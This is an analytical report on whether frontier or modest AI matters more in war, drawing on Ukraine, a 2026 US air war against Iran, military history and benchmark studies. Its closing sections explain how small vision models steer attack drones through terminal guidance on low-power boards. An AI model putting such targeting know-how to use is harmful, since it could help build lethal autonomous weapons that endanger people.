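# Does AI that changes wars have to be frontier AI?

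## The question and its terms

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer drones, recognise vehicles in video, choose targets, draft plans, break into computer networks and write propaganda. These systems differ greatly in size and cost. The guidance modules that Ukrainian units fit to small attack drones are at the cheap end. With one module described by DroneXL (2026), a pilot marks a target from up to a kilometre away, and the software then flies the drone into it, even if jamming has cut the radio link. The news agency RBC-Ukraine put the price of such a module at $50 to $100, while *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) put it at $300. General-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude are at the expensive end. They run in large data centres, and training one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing,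 according to the defence magazine War on the Rocks.

People disagree about whether frontier AI or more modest systems matter most in war. Some hold that modest systems already serve the uses that matter, and their best evidence comes from Ukraine. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on interviews with dozens of officials and manufacturers. It found that Ukrainian firms choose to train small models on small datasets because the models fit on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly when conditions at the front change. Much of the underlying vision software is free, so if these small models are the AI that matters in war, almost any state can have it.

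Others hold that the decisive uses need the most capable models, or soon will. In *The Military Needs Frontier Models*, published by the US Army's press, Szewczyk (2025) argued that the largest models handle complexity better and keep track of more context than smaller ones, and warned against "good enough" AI where the stakes are high. US Cyber Command, which conducts the American military's hacking, seems to agree. Its chief AI officer said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that the command wants the strongest models available, whatever their country of origin. This position is hard to refute because it includes a claim about the near future, and no record of past fighting can settle what next year's models will do.

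### Frontier, modest, narrow, small

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A model that led the rankings in 2024 is no longer at the frontier in late 2026, even though the model itself has not changed. The US government's 2024 definition is much the same, describing a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on public benchmarks and similar assessments, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Frontier models are usually closed, meaning that customers can use them but cannot hold a copy.

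A *modest system* is anything well short of the frontier. It may be a *narrow model*, which its developers trained for one kind of task, such as finding vehicles in video. It may also be a small general model, or a general model a year or more old. A narrow model need not be small, because size refers to the computing power and memory a model needs, not its range of tasks. A network trained only on satellite images could be enormous. A small model can also be general. In Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025), a representative of Scale AI described a language model small enough for a laptop that could still speed up operational planning after enemy jamming had cut a unit off from its headquarters. A narrow model's skill at spotting tanks is therefore not evidence about whether a small general model can plan an offensive.

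An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so no supplier can switch it off. The *capability lag* is how long open-weight models take to reach a level of ability after a frontier model does. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put it at less than a year.

*Terminal guidance* steers a drone through the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen. *Automatic target recognition* finds and classifies military objects in images or other sensor data. On drones, both run on *edge hardware*, the small, low-power computers on board. A *decision-support system* helps a headquarters gather intelligence, choose targets or draft plans. Testers often measure hacking ability on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network.

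### Big AI or small AI

The argument became public in American defence circles in 2024, when Defense One's *Is ‘Big AI’ beating 'small AI'* described a Defense Department pursuing both large models that need vast computing and small models that work without an internet connection. The article was prompted by a paper by Gaël Varoquaux, Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker on the "bigger-is-better" habit in AI research. They argued that the gains from scale shrink quickly while the computing and energy required keep climbing, and that the habit concentrates power in a few firms. Their paper did not deal with war, but Defense One applied the argument to drones under jamming and outposts short of power and bandwidth. It also raised the concern that a research field fixed on giant models would leave too few experts to teach soldiers how to build small ones.

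Two practitioners put the case more bluntly to the magazine. Pete Warden, who runs a company that embeds AI in devices, said that models were already good enough for problems like drone tracking, and that the hard part was getting realistic data and fitting the models onto hardware. Drew Breunig, a data scientist, sorted AI into "gods" (superhuman general systems), "interns" (assistants that an expert supervises) and "cogs" (models tuned to do one thing with very few errors). He thought researchers were pursuing gods even though most real applications needed cogs, and that a tiny model could beat a giant general one at the task it was tuned for. Warden had a product to sell, and neither offered trial results, though the claim about drone tracking can be tested in battle.

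The White House's October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* predicted that shared, multi-purpose AI might come to do many of the jobs that agencies had given to separate, purpose-built tools. CSIS noted that the memorandum mostly leaves out the application-specific AI of 2012 to 2022, which is used in face recognition and autonomous vehicles. The software on Ukrainian drones is also this kind of AI.

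The bet on frontier AI continued under President Trump. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In June Trump replaced the Biden memorandum with his own, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on it again referred to keeping pace with the frontier.

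By then the advocates of smaller models had a somewhat different argument, about which models can run at the front. Sherman Williams, a Navy veteran who invests in defence start-ups, conceded to Defense One (2026) that no start-up would beat the big models on reasoning tests. But he argued that a model 85 percent as capable, running on a patchy network at the front, is more useful than a better one in a data centre that nobody can reach. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute made the same point in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. This argument does not show that the models that can run at the front are good enough. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models perform roughly 30 percent worse on edge hardware than in the laboratory, and that reasoning models on drones are far too slow for combat. If a unit uses a modest model because nothing else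 will fit on the aircraft, its choice is little evidence of whether it would gain from a better one.

Much of the disagreement is between people who have different uses of AI in mind. Tracking a drone is a fixed task with a result that anyone can check. Szewczyk's case for large models rests on work like planning an operation, which is open-ended and harder to check. The answer may therefore depend on the particular use of AI in war.

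### An engagement, a campaign, a war

AI can affect a war at three levels. An *engagement* is a single fight, such as one drone attacking one truck, one air strike, or one intrusion into a network. A *campaign* is a series of operations, over weeks or months, towards a military aim such as taking a region or cutting off an army's supplies. The *outcome of the war* is who wins and on what terms. AI is *war-changing* if it alters the course of a campaign or the outcome of a war. Improving single engagements is not enough on its own, but it is much easier to measure, and most published figures measure it.

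The American air war against Iran in 2026 shows how much AI's effects can differ between the levels of a war. US forces used the Maven Smart System, targeting software from Palantir. For most of its history, Maven relied on computer vision, an older and narrower kind of AI that recognises objects in images. According to an official whom Steckler cites, computer vision raised the number of targets that staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's frontier model Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. At the level of the engagement, AI seems to have made the force faster. But Steckler judges that the speed brought no strategic success, and compares the bombing with that of Vietnam, where the number of sorties and bombs was a notoriously poor measure of progress. By this account the bombing did not win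 the war, so it would be false to claim that AI won it.

### Three questions for every use

The *capability threshold* is the least capable system that does a job well enough for a force to use it. It can be very low, and sometimes the job needs no AI at all. In the Second World War, British controllers used a simple geometrical rule, the "Tizzy angle", to direct fighters towards German bombers. NDU Press (2026), the publisher of the US National Defense University, credits the rule with raising the interception rate to about 90 percent when controllers knew the bombers' altitude. In Ukraine, a spool of fibre-optic cable is an alternative to terminal guidance. It also defeats jamming and contains almost no software.

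The *returns above the threshold* are how much a better system adds once a system is good enough, which may be a great deal or almost nothing. If guided drones already reach their targets 70 to 80 percent of the time, as CSIS found, flawless guidance could add only about a third more hits. (A drone that searched for its own targets would be doing a different job, with its own threshold.) The Iran figures suggest that something other than processing targets, perhaps aircraft or munitions, limited the pace. Claude is said to have multiplied the targeting rate by five, which looks like a strong return, but 13,000 targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, well below even the 1,000 a day that computer vision alone was said to allow. These figures count different things, so it would be rash to rely on them heavily.

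Does the gain survive when the enemy has better AI? Commanders like to say that "the enemy gets a vote", as the law professor Scott Sullivan recalls in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026). Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable decoys, smokescreens and heat-masking cloaks, and Steckler notes reports that China trains soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. CSIS found that target-recognition models need constant retraining because of such countermeasures. Better enemy AI is probably a bigger problem for some uses than for others. It makes little difference to how hard a truck in a field is to target, but defenders can use a frontier model to find and repair flaws in a computer network, and last year's hacking tool may then no longer work. In cyber conflict, the threshold therefore rises with the frontier, and a side that stays a year behind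 may never reach it.

### What hangs on the answer

The answer matters most for a desperate belligerent, a state or armed group that is losing and will run large risks to avoid defeat. If it needs frontier AI, whoever controls the frontier models can refuse it. Suppliers do try to set limits, even on their own government. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk because the company restricted military use of Claude. Less than 24 hours later, Sullivan writes, American forces reportedly used Claude as they began operations in Iran. Washington has since tried to remove suppliers' power to refuse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to drop AI companies that repeatedly limit government use and to ensure that no company can disable, without prior approval, a system that troops depend on. A losing state that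 rents its AI from abroad could not enforce such rules on its supplier.

Refusing access to a frontier model does not fully keep others from gaining its capabilities, though. War on the Rocks explains that a developer can use a method called distillation to train a cheap copy on a frontier model's answers, and that the copy can come close to the original's performance without the developer having access to the original's internals. Because the capability lag is also short, a refusal seems to delay access rather than prevent it, except where the threshold keeps rising. But a side that expects to lose within months may not have time to wait.

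It may instead be tempted to rely on a powerful system it cannot vet. Even the makers cannot fully vet such systems. A person close to the Pentagon's talks with AI companies said in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) that the companies do not fully understand how their models will respond in some situations, or why. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, considers commercial models a much greater safety and security threat than purpose-built military ones. The Pentagon nevertheless declared in its January strategy, quoted by Sullivan, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The United States has the world's richest military and no enemy army near its cities, so a government facing defeat has more reason to gamble. The gamble may still fail. Steckler expects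 a total war to remove most of the obstacles to military AI, but warns that an army that waits for the war to begin may find it too late to rebuild itself around the technology.

If modest systems are enough, the gap between the frontier and everyone else does not restrain the losing side. Ruzic (2026) goes further in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, arguing that scarcity pushes America's adversaries towards choices that make their weapons deadlier than well-funded Western procurement allows. This thesis about how armies buy weapons rests partly on strike data from Russia's Lancet drone and may not hold everywhere. Even the weaker conclusion is troubling, because a desperate government would be limited by shortages of drones, explosives and people to launch them, and no AI company could do anything about its software.

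## When better technology changes a war: theory and historical studies

Two small models help explain why a much better weapon may do little for the army that has it. Both use invented numbers to show how the arithmetic works.

### A strike as a chain

To destroy an enemy vehicle, an army has to find it, identify it correctly, get a weapon to it and hit it. If one step fails, the strike fails, so the chance of success is a product:

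P(success) = P(find) × P(identify) × P(reach) × P(hit)

Each term is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps worked. Suppose a sector holds 300 enemy vehicles and the four chances on any day are 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. The product is 0.04, so the army hits about 12 vehicles a day. A term cannot exceed 1, so the weakest step has the most room for improvement. Raising identification from 0.8 to 1 would increase daily hits from 12 to 15, while raising scouting from 0.2 to 1 would increase them to 60.

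The formula leaves out limits on staff time. Suppose the scouts report 60 vehicles a day (a fifth of the 300), but headquarters staff can examine only 50 reports. They identify 40 vehicles correctly, 20 weapons arrive, and 10 hit. Headquarters then installs software that lets the same staff examine 250 reports a day, five times as many. The scouts still report only 60 vehicles, so hits rise from 10 to 12. If the army had doubled its scouts instead, hits would have stayed at 10, because the staff could not have examined the extra reports. If it does both, it gets 24 hits. The software therefore adds 2 hits a day with the original number of scouts and 14 with twice as many.

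Something like this may have happened in the American air war against Iran. But a commander whose targeting staff sit idle has a good reason to buy more scouting drones, so a gain that is wasted this month may become useful next year, if the war lasts that long.

### A contest between two sides

In the chain model, the enemy is a fixed set of obstacles. In a second model, the enemy can improve too. The economist Gordon Tullock used this model for lobbying, and others have since applied it to war. If *a* and *b* are the effective strengths of sides A and B, then A's share of success (territory, say, or battles won) is a/(a+b). In the table below, A is losing. A modest AI system multiplies a side's strength by 1.5, and a superior one doubles it.

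| Who has AI | A's strength | B's strength | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Only A, modest | 90 | 140 | 39% |
| Both, modest | 90 | 210 | 30% |
| A modest, B superior | 90 | 280 | 24% |
| Only B, modest | 60 | 210 | 22% |

When both sides multiply their strength by the same number, each side's share of the total returns to where it began. If B's system is better, A ends up worse off than before either side had AI, even though A's forces have improved by half. A would do even worse without its modest system. A losing state may therefore need modest AI to avoid losing faster, even if that AI doesn't help it recover. To match B, A would need to multiply its strength by about 2.3 while B's stayed the same.

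Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, studied a version in which both strengths are raised to a power, so that small advantages count for more. A side that is 10 percent stronger gets 52 percent in the plain model and 62 percent when the power is five. Equal percentage gains by both sides cancel out in either model, but a slight lead in AI would matter much more in Hirshleifer's version.

The model treats attack and defence alike, which is a serious gap. In 1914 both sides had machine guns and quick-firing artillery. Neither got a lasting advantage from them, but the weapons helped defenders more than attackers, and a war of movement turned into years of trench fighting. A system that both sides adopt can therefore change the course of a campaign by making it hard for anyone to advance, even if it does not change the balance between them.

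### Who gains from a new technology

Both models assume that a side with a new technology can turn it into strength. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, proposed adoption-capacity theory to explain why only some can. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of Horowitz's 2010 book, an adopter needs money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates.

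Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and a lot of organisational change. Britain's navy pioneered them, but the American and Japanese navies did more to reorganise around them and fought the great carrier battles of 1942. Suicide bombing costs very little, but it requires an armed group to abandon the skills and habits that gave its older members their standing. The Basque group ETA, which was decades old when the method spread, never adopted it.

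On this theory, an army that can reorganise may gain a lot from a cheap model, while one that cannot gains little even from a lead at the frontier. The American military may be slow to reorganise. Steckler points out that the US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. Defeat might speed up reorganisation by discrediting the people who resist it, though it also uses up money and trained staff. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, a 2018 article, Horowitz left open how much innovators would gain from military AI. If it draws mainly on commercial technology, it may spread fast and leave them little advantage. If commercial technology proves hard to adapt, existing powers such as the United States and China could gain more by moving first, and states that fail to adapt could lose more.

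The theory's weak point is measuring an army's capacity to change. It is easy to say that an army lacked this capacity after it has failed to change. Horowitz measured terrorist groups' flexibility by their age. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and security scholars, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli objected that age did not fit the management research behind the theory and that size was a better measure. If scholars cannot agree on how to measure flexibility in past cases, they will struggle to predict which army will make good use of AI.

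Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, argues that how widely a technology spreads matters more than who invents it. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) compares the industrial revolutions. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, in part because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who used new machinery across many industries. By this reasoning, an army with year-old models in every brigade could get more from AI than a rival with the best model but only a few hundred people who know how to use it.

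However, Ding's argument is about economic growth over decades, and those fighting a war may have only months. Some uses of AI can also matter without spreading widely. One skilled team with one very capable model might be enough to disable a power grid. Ding's theory would be a poor guide to that case, as it would have been to the atomic bomb.

The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin comes closest to saying that the frontier does not matter, at least for weak groups such as rebels and terrorists. Cronin's *Power to the People* (2020) traces how dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle reached these groups, and finds that they seldom use the most advanced technology of their day. They prefer technology that is cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and already on sale. This implies that open-weight models and hobby drones will be more useful to them than anything in a frontier laboratory.

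That prediction could be wrong for two reasons. First, a weapon that suits terrorism may not suit holding ground against an army, so what Cronin found about small groups may not apply to a state losing a conventional war. Second, the theory depends on a gap between advanced and accessible technology. Dynamite stayed much the same for decades after Alfred Nobel patented it, but with AI the capability lag is short, so a group using merely accessible technology could still have something very powerful.

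### Skill and wealth

In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle makes the best-known historical argument against technology as the key to victory. Biddle claimed that twentieth-century land battles depended most on *force employment*, the tactics and doctrine by which armies use what they have. By 1914 firepower had made it suicidal to move large bodies of troops in the open. Armies that survived learned what Biddle calls the modern system, which combines cover, concealment, dispersion, suppressing fire and small units that can manoeuvre independently, with reserves and defences in depth behind them. Without it, armies suffered more with each improvement in the enemy's weapons.

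The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of Biddle's book, describes how he chose three battles that ought to have favoured explanations based on numbers or technology, and also used statistics and computer simulation. In Operation Michael in 1918, German infantry broke through British lines on the Somme, which no attacker had managed in years of trench warfare with much the same weapons. In Operation Goodwood in 1944, the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans but failed to break out of Normandy because the German defences were deep and well hidden. The third case was the Gulf War of 1991, which many people see as a triumph of American technology. Biddle accepted that the technology was important, but argued that it could do so much damage only because the Iraqis had prepared their positions badly. The experts who forecast American losses before that war had carefully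 counted troops and weapons, but even the closest forecast was more than double the actual losses, and most were more than ten times too high.

If Biddle is right, AI that finds and hits targets faster will hurt a careless army badly and a careful one much less. An advantage in AI would make differences in skill matter more, but it would change fairly little between two skilled armies. However, Biddle's evidence comes from a period in which hiding worked, and cheap sensors that watch a whole front all day might make even good concealment fail. Biddle expected the modern system to survive better sensors, but the battles in the book cannot show whether that is correct.

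Michael Beckley, another political scientist, thought that Biddle and others had overlooked wealth. In a 2010 study, he reanalyzed 381 battles since 1900 that Biddle and a colleague, Stephen Long, had studied. The measure of effectiveness was the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. Biddle and Long had found that education, culture, democracy and relations between soldiers and politicians all affected this ratio. Beckley added one variable, the two sides' relative income per person. The side with the higher income consistently did better, soldier for soldier. Once he accounted for income, the effects of education disappeared, as did most of the effects of culture, and democracy seemed to make armies fight slightly worse. Military spending per soldier also stopped mattering when he included all the factors, which suggests that a poor state cannot simply buy effectiveness.

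Beckley's explanation is that rich economies supply things that are hard to buy abroad, such as technicians, spare parts, good managers and reliable equipment. Fascist Italy, for example, spent more on its forces in the mid-1930s than Britain, France or the United States did, but it had little modern industry and entered the Second World War with obsolete aircraft and tiny tanks. By analogy, a poor state that downloads a good model may lack the people and computers to keep it working at the front, so the richer side would get more out of the same software.

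But the casualty ratio measures how well soldiers fight, not who wins. Beckley notes that the materially weaker side has won about half of all modern wars, partly because war is most likely when the weaker side's greater resolve makes up for its lack of strength. A country can also lose more men than its enemy in every battle and still win if it has enough of them. So even a large improvement in effectiveness, from AI or anything else, may not decide who wins.

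### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

A losing state might try to steal technology it cannot develop, but Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argued that this has become much harder. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, the most advanced warship of its day. Modern China struggled to match American stealth fighters, despite far better access to foreign technology and a large espionage effort. Gilli and Gilli attributed the difference to the complexity of military technology, which has grown so much that it outweighs the help imitators get from globalisation and better communications.

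In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli said that an impurity in a turbine blade or a slightly misplaced fastener can destroy an aircraft. The knowledge that prevents such mistakes, he said, is largely in the heads of thousands of workers. China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, but its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests for reasons its engineers could not find. Gilli disagreed with political scientists, who often told him that a state with enough will can succeed. He said that will cannot replace experience, which takes a long time to build. A desperate government has little time to build it, however strong its will.

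AI fits this argument only in part. A jet engine made from stolen drawings may explode, but a copied model file works exactly as the original does on suitable hardware, because the know-how that went into training the model is already in the file. The chips, the battlefield data, and the engineers who connect the model to radios, sensors and weapons are still hard to copy. The argument is therefore stronger for an air force that wants autonomous fighter jets than for a hacking unit that needs only a model and some servers.

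The same interview shows how forecasts of this kind can go wrong. In 2019 Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded away, and that drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures and hard to develop well. Within four years Russia and Ukraine were using drones in enormous numbers. The forecast perhaps went wrong because most of these drones were small and simple. Experts had been debating whether many states could operate aircraft like the American Predator, and the answer mattered less than they thought.

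### Drones in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh

The historical study closest to the question of AI is about those larger drones. Calcara and colleagues (2022), including both Gillis, tested the claim that drones had revolutionised war. If they had, drones should get past air defences, help the weaker side and make close combat unnecessary. The researchers looked for these effects in three wars that other writers had cited as proof of the revolution. They focused on drones heavier than 600 kilograms, such as Turkey's Bayraktar TB2. Their sources were news reports, open-source assessments and published studies, which they compared with one another because many accounts of recent wars are unreliable.

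In Libya in 2019 and 2020, forces under General Khalifa Haftar besieged the internationally recognised government in Tripoli. Turkey gave the government 12 TB2 drones in mid-2019, and Haftar's Russian-made air defences destroyed them within months. Over the whole campaign the government lost 22 of its 24 drones. In November 2019 Turkey sent anti-aircraft missiles and a powerful jamming system. The missiles shot down Haftar's drones and the jamming blinded his radars, so the government's drones could fly again. Turkey also brought in thousands of Syrian fighters. The siege failed, which Calcara and colleagues credit to the Turkish intervention as a whole. In terms of the chain, the early drones had a very low chance of reaching their targets, and the jamming raised that chance.

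Such an advantage can disappear quickly, as Turkey's did in Syria. In the battle for Idlib in early 2020, Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, jammed the air defences, and used drones both to attack and to direct artillery. Then the Syrians stopped using mobile phones and switched to paper messages, a countermeasure that cost almost nothing. The drones were as good as before, but Turkey could no longer find targets easily, and according to Calcara and colleagues it abruptly lost its military advantage.

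Nagorno-Karabakh is the hardest case for the sceptics, because in 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenia there in 44 days using some of the same types of drone that had failed elsewhere. Azerbaijan converted old An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and sent them ahead as bait. Armenian radars revealed their positions when they switched on to track the biplanes, and Azerbaijan then struck the radars with missiles and exploding drones. Many of the Armenian systems dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and some could not detect small targets at all. Azerbaijan also had more than three times Armenia's defence budget and extensive Turkish help. In the decisive battle, for the city of Shusha, fog kept the drones from striking. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces, who had marched for five days through forests and over cliffs, took the city in street fighting.

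Calcara and colleagues concluded that drones had not reversed the balance of power in any of the three wars. Their finding is persuasive about what drones can do alone but weaker about whether drones were necessary, since they also say that the later strikes in Libya helped to tilt the balance and that drones greatly multiplied Azerbaijan's strength. The three cases don't show whether Azerbaijan would have won in 44 days without drones, because in each war drones arrived together with jamming, advisers, money and foreign fighters. The distinction matters for AI because a system may be useless to an army that lacks other resources but very valuable to one that has them.

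The cases also offer little evidence about the small, cheap drones that came to dominate in Ukraine, and Calcara and colleagues limited their claims to the drones of the time. But in these wars, relatively modest drones worked only when skilled people combined them with other systems. Foreigners operated every drone in the Libyan campaign, so both sides depended on suppliers for crews as well as hardware. According to *The drone revolution?*, a later article on the dispute between enthusiasts and sceptics, most studies of how well drones work in military campaigns concern American interventions, which hold few lessons for other kinds of war.

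### A losing side's wonder weapons

Unlike the losing sides in these wars, Nazi Germany invested heavily in technology more advanced than anyone else's. From June 1944 it fired about 10,000 V-1 flying bombs at England, and from September it fired about 3,000 V-2s, the first long-range ballistic missiles, at London, Antwerp and other cities. The two weapons killed nearly 9,000 people in Britain. But the Allied armies hardly slowed down, and Germany surrendered in May 1945.

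The V-2 was close to perfect at one step of the chain, getting past defences. It fell faster than sound, and no defence could stop it. But it often landed miles from its aiming point, so it was useless against anything smaller than a city. Germany also had little idea where its weapons were landing, and British intelligence used double agents to send back false reports. Each V-2 carried about a tonne of explosive, so all of them together delivered roughly 3,000 tonnes. In October 1944 the Royal Air Force dropped about three times as much on the city of Duisburg in a single day.

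The V-1 was slower and much simpler than the V-2, and the contest model describes it better. The Allies moved their anti-aircraft guns to the coast and gave them better radar and shells that exploded when they came near a target. In their first week on the coast, the guns destroyed about 17 percent of the flying bombs that came within range, and by the end of August about 74 percent. Even so, the V-1 was probably the better investment. By a British wartime estimate, the Allies spent several times as much on countering it as Germany spent on building and firing it. The more advanced V-2 cost far more, and more people died building it, most of them concentration-camp prisoners, than were killed by its explosions.

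Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the invasion of France, later wrote that the landings might have been impossible if Germany had had its V-weapons six months earlier and aimed them at the ports of southern England. He may have been too gloomy, given how inaccurate they were. Still, the weapons failed as much because of their timing and targets as because of their engineering. Hitler wanted revenge for the bombing of German cities, and even an inaccurate weapon could hit London. A desperate government may well use advanced AI just as badly, for similar reasons.

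### A technology without a precedent

The effect of a new weapon can't always be predicted from the record of earlier ones, even when that record is accurate. In early 1945 there were good grounds for thinking that no single weapon ends a war, because poison gas, tanks and the V-2 had all disappointed their backers over the previous thirty years. That August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which surrendered within days. Few historians would call the atomic bomb just another weapon, though they still disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration of war did more to bring about the surrender.

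AI might break with the historical record in a different way. Horowitz, Biddle and Beckley treat human capacity as the scarce resource: officers who can reorganise, soldiers who can carry out difficult tactics, managers who can keep equipment running. Unlike a tank, a sufficiently capable AI system might supply some of this capacity by planning, training recruits or writing the software that connects one weapon to another. It could then improve every link of the chain at once. In the example above, raising each of the four chances by a quarter would lift the daily hits from 12 to about 29, provided the staff could keep up, whereas a fivefold gain in one place added only two hits a day.

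Past wars cannot show whether advanced AI will give one side a decisive advantage, because no army in them had a machine that could do a staff officer's job. They do give reasons for doubt. Someone must still build the drones and make the explosives, and the enemy will look for countermeasures like switching off its phones. But the lack of a precedent does not support people who expect a decisive advantage either. If AI is as new as they believe, history can neither confirm nor refute their forecasts.

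## Laboratory tests of small vision and flight models

Attacking a target involves finding, identifying, reaching and hitting it, and the software on a small attack drone mostly handles the last two steps. Engineers can test this software outside a war. Most published tests have civilian purposes, such as counting cars or spotting weeds, but they often use the same hardware as combat drones. Steckler notes that both Russian and Ukrainian drones have carried Jetson boards, small computers from the American chipmaker Nvidia, which Russia obtains on the grey market. The tests are good evidence of how little computing the job needs, but weaker evidence of how the software would perform in combat, because cars in a traffic survey, unlike many military targets, aren't deliberately hidden.

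### From camera frame to steering correction

A drone's camera takes perhaps 30 images a second. The software shrinks each one, often to 640 by 640 pixels, and passes it through a *detector*, a neural network that draws boxes around the objects it recognises. Each box has a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. The best-known family of detectors is YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once". A YOLO network produces all its boxes in a single pass, which is much faster than first picking out regions that might contain something and then classifying each one, as many earlier detectors did.

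The detector processes each image separately, so a second program, the *tracker*, matches the truck's box in one image to its box in the next. It predicts the truck's new position, usually with a Kalman filter (a standard method of combining a prediction with a noisy measurement), and picks the box that fits best. Tracking is harder from a drone than from a fixed camera because a sudden turn shifts the whole picture. According to *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026), some trackers therefore correct for the camera's movement. Others keep boxes with low confidence scores, since a truck half behind a tree may produce only a weak detection.

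In terminal guidance, the tracker locks on to the object the pilot marked. If the object drifts left of the aim point, the software turns the drone left. The next image shows whether the turn was big enough, and the loop repeats until the drone arrives. This is fairly easy for a neural network because it has to follow only one object for a few seconds and can correct its last error with each new image.

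The loop does need a steady supply of positions, so a slow detector is a problem. *SDG-Track* (2025), a system for following small drones in high-resolution video, pairs a slow detector with a fast follower that tracks the target between detections. On a Jetson Orin Nano, one of the smaller boards, the detector processes only 6.7 full-size images a second. The smallest YOLO model ran at 23.8 images a second, but the designers judged that it could not reliably tell a tiny, distant drone from the background, which put it below the capability threshold for this job.

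### Size, speed and power

The smallest version of YOLO11, released in 2024, has 2.6 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Even small language models usually have hundreds of millions or billions. The 2026 traffic review compared three sizes of YOLO11 on a Jetson Orin NX, a mid-range board, using VisDrone, a collection of drone images from Chinese cities and countryside.

| YOLO11 version | Parameters | Accuracy score | Images a second, 10-watt limit | Images a second, 40-watt limit |
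|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 2.6 million | 37.6 | 43.7 | 93.5 |
| Small | 9.4 million | 41.6 | 24.5 | 62.9 |
| Medium | 20.0 million | 46.3 | 11.5 | 29.5 |

The accuracy score is *mean average precision*, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. In this test, a box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. The watts are limits the researchers set on the board, which may have used less. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports a measured 11.4 watts for a drone-image detector running at 24.3 images a second on the Orin Nano. That is about as much power as an LED light bulb uses, and far less than the motors of a small quadcopter use.

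Published speeds are only a rough guide because they depend heavily on software and settings. The same paper reports a speed of 37.3 images a second for YOLO11 nano on the Orin Nano, while the SDG-Track paper reports 120.6 for the same model on the same type of board.

How much a bigger model helps depends on the view. On VisDrone, which has cluttered scenes and ten kinds of object, the medium model scored almost a quarter higher than the nano. The traffic researchers also used photographs of roads in Cyprus, taken from straight above at heights of 150 to 250 metres. On these, the medium model scored 95.1 and the nano 94.0, a gain of about one point for nearly eight times as many parameters. A very small model is therefore enough to spot vehicles on an open road from above.

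### Where the 30 percent figure comes from

Steckler reports that the best edge detectors perform roughly 30 percent worse than laboratory versions. The linked source, *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025), compares detectors of many sizes on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. It does not measure how much performance a model loses when engineers move it onto a drone. The nano version of YOLO26, a 2025 release, scored 39.8, the large version scored about 53, and the best rival system scored 56.5. The nano's score is 25 percent below the large version's and 30 percent below the rival's, and Steckler's figure probably comes from the second comparison.

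"Worse" therefore means that a small model scores lower than a big one on ordinary photographs. The COCO score is also stricter than the one in the table above. It averages results over ten levels of required overlap, from 50 to 95 percent, so a detector scores lower if it draws a box slightly too large. A drone can still hit a truck with an imprecise box, so the figure does not mean 30 percent more misses.

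Moving a model to a small computer need not reduce its accuracy much. Engineers usually store the parameters with fewer digits to save memory and time, and Sapkota and Karkee report that YOLO26 keeps nearly its full score after this change. But Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025), in *RF-DETR*, found that a simple conversion cut one detector's score from 55 to 0.5. They restored the score by changing a setting in the export software.

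Steckler also writes that the kind of detector traditionally fitted to drones has generally plateaued. The YOLO family provides decent evidence for this. Its 2020 nano model scored 34.3 on the COCO benchmark, the 2023 model 37.3, the 2024 model 39.5 and the 2025 model 39.8, so the latest gain was only 0.3 points. *YOLO Evolution* (Jegham, Koh and colleagues, 2024) tested successive versions on traffic signs, African wildlife and ships, and found that the newest, YOLOv12, had no clear advantage over YOLO11 despite its more complicated design.

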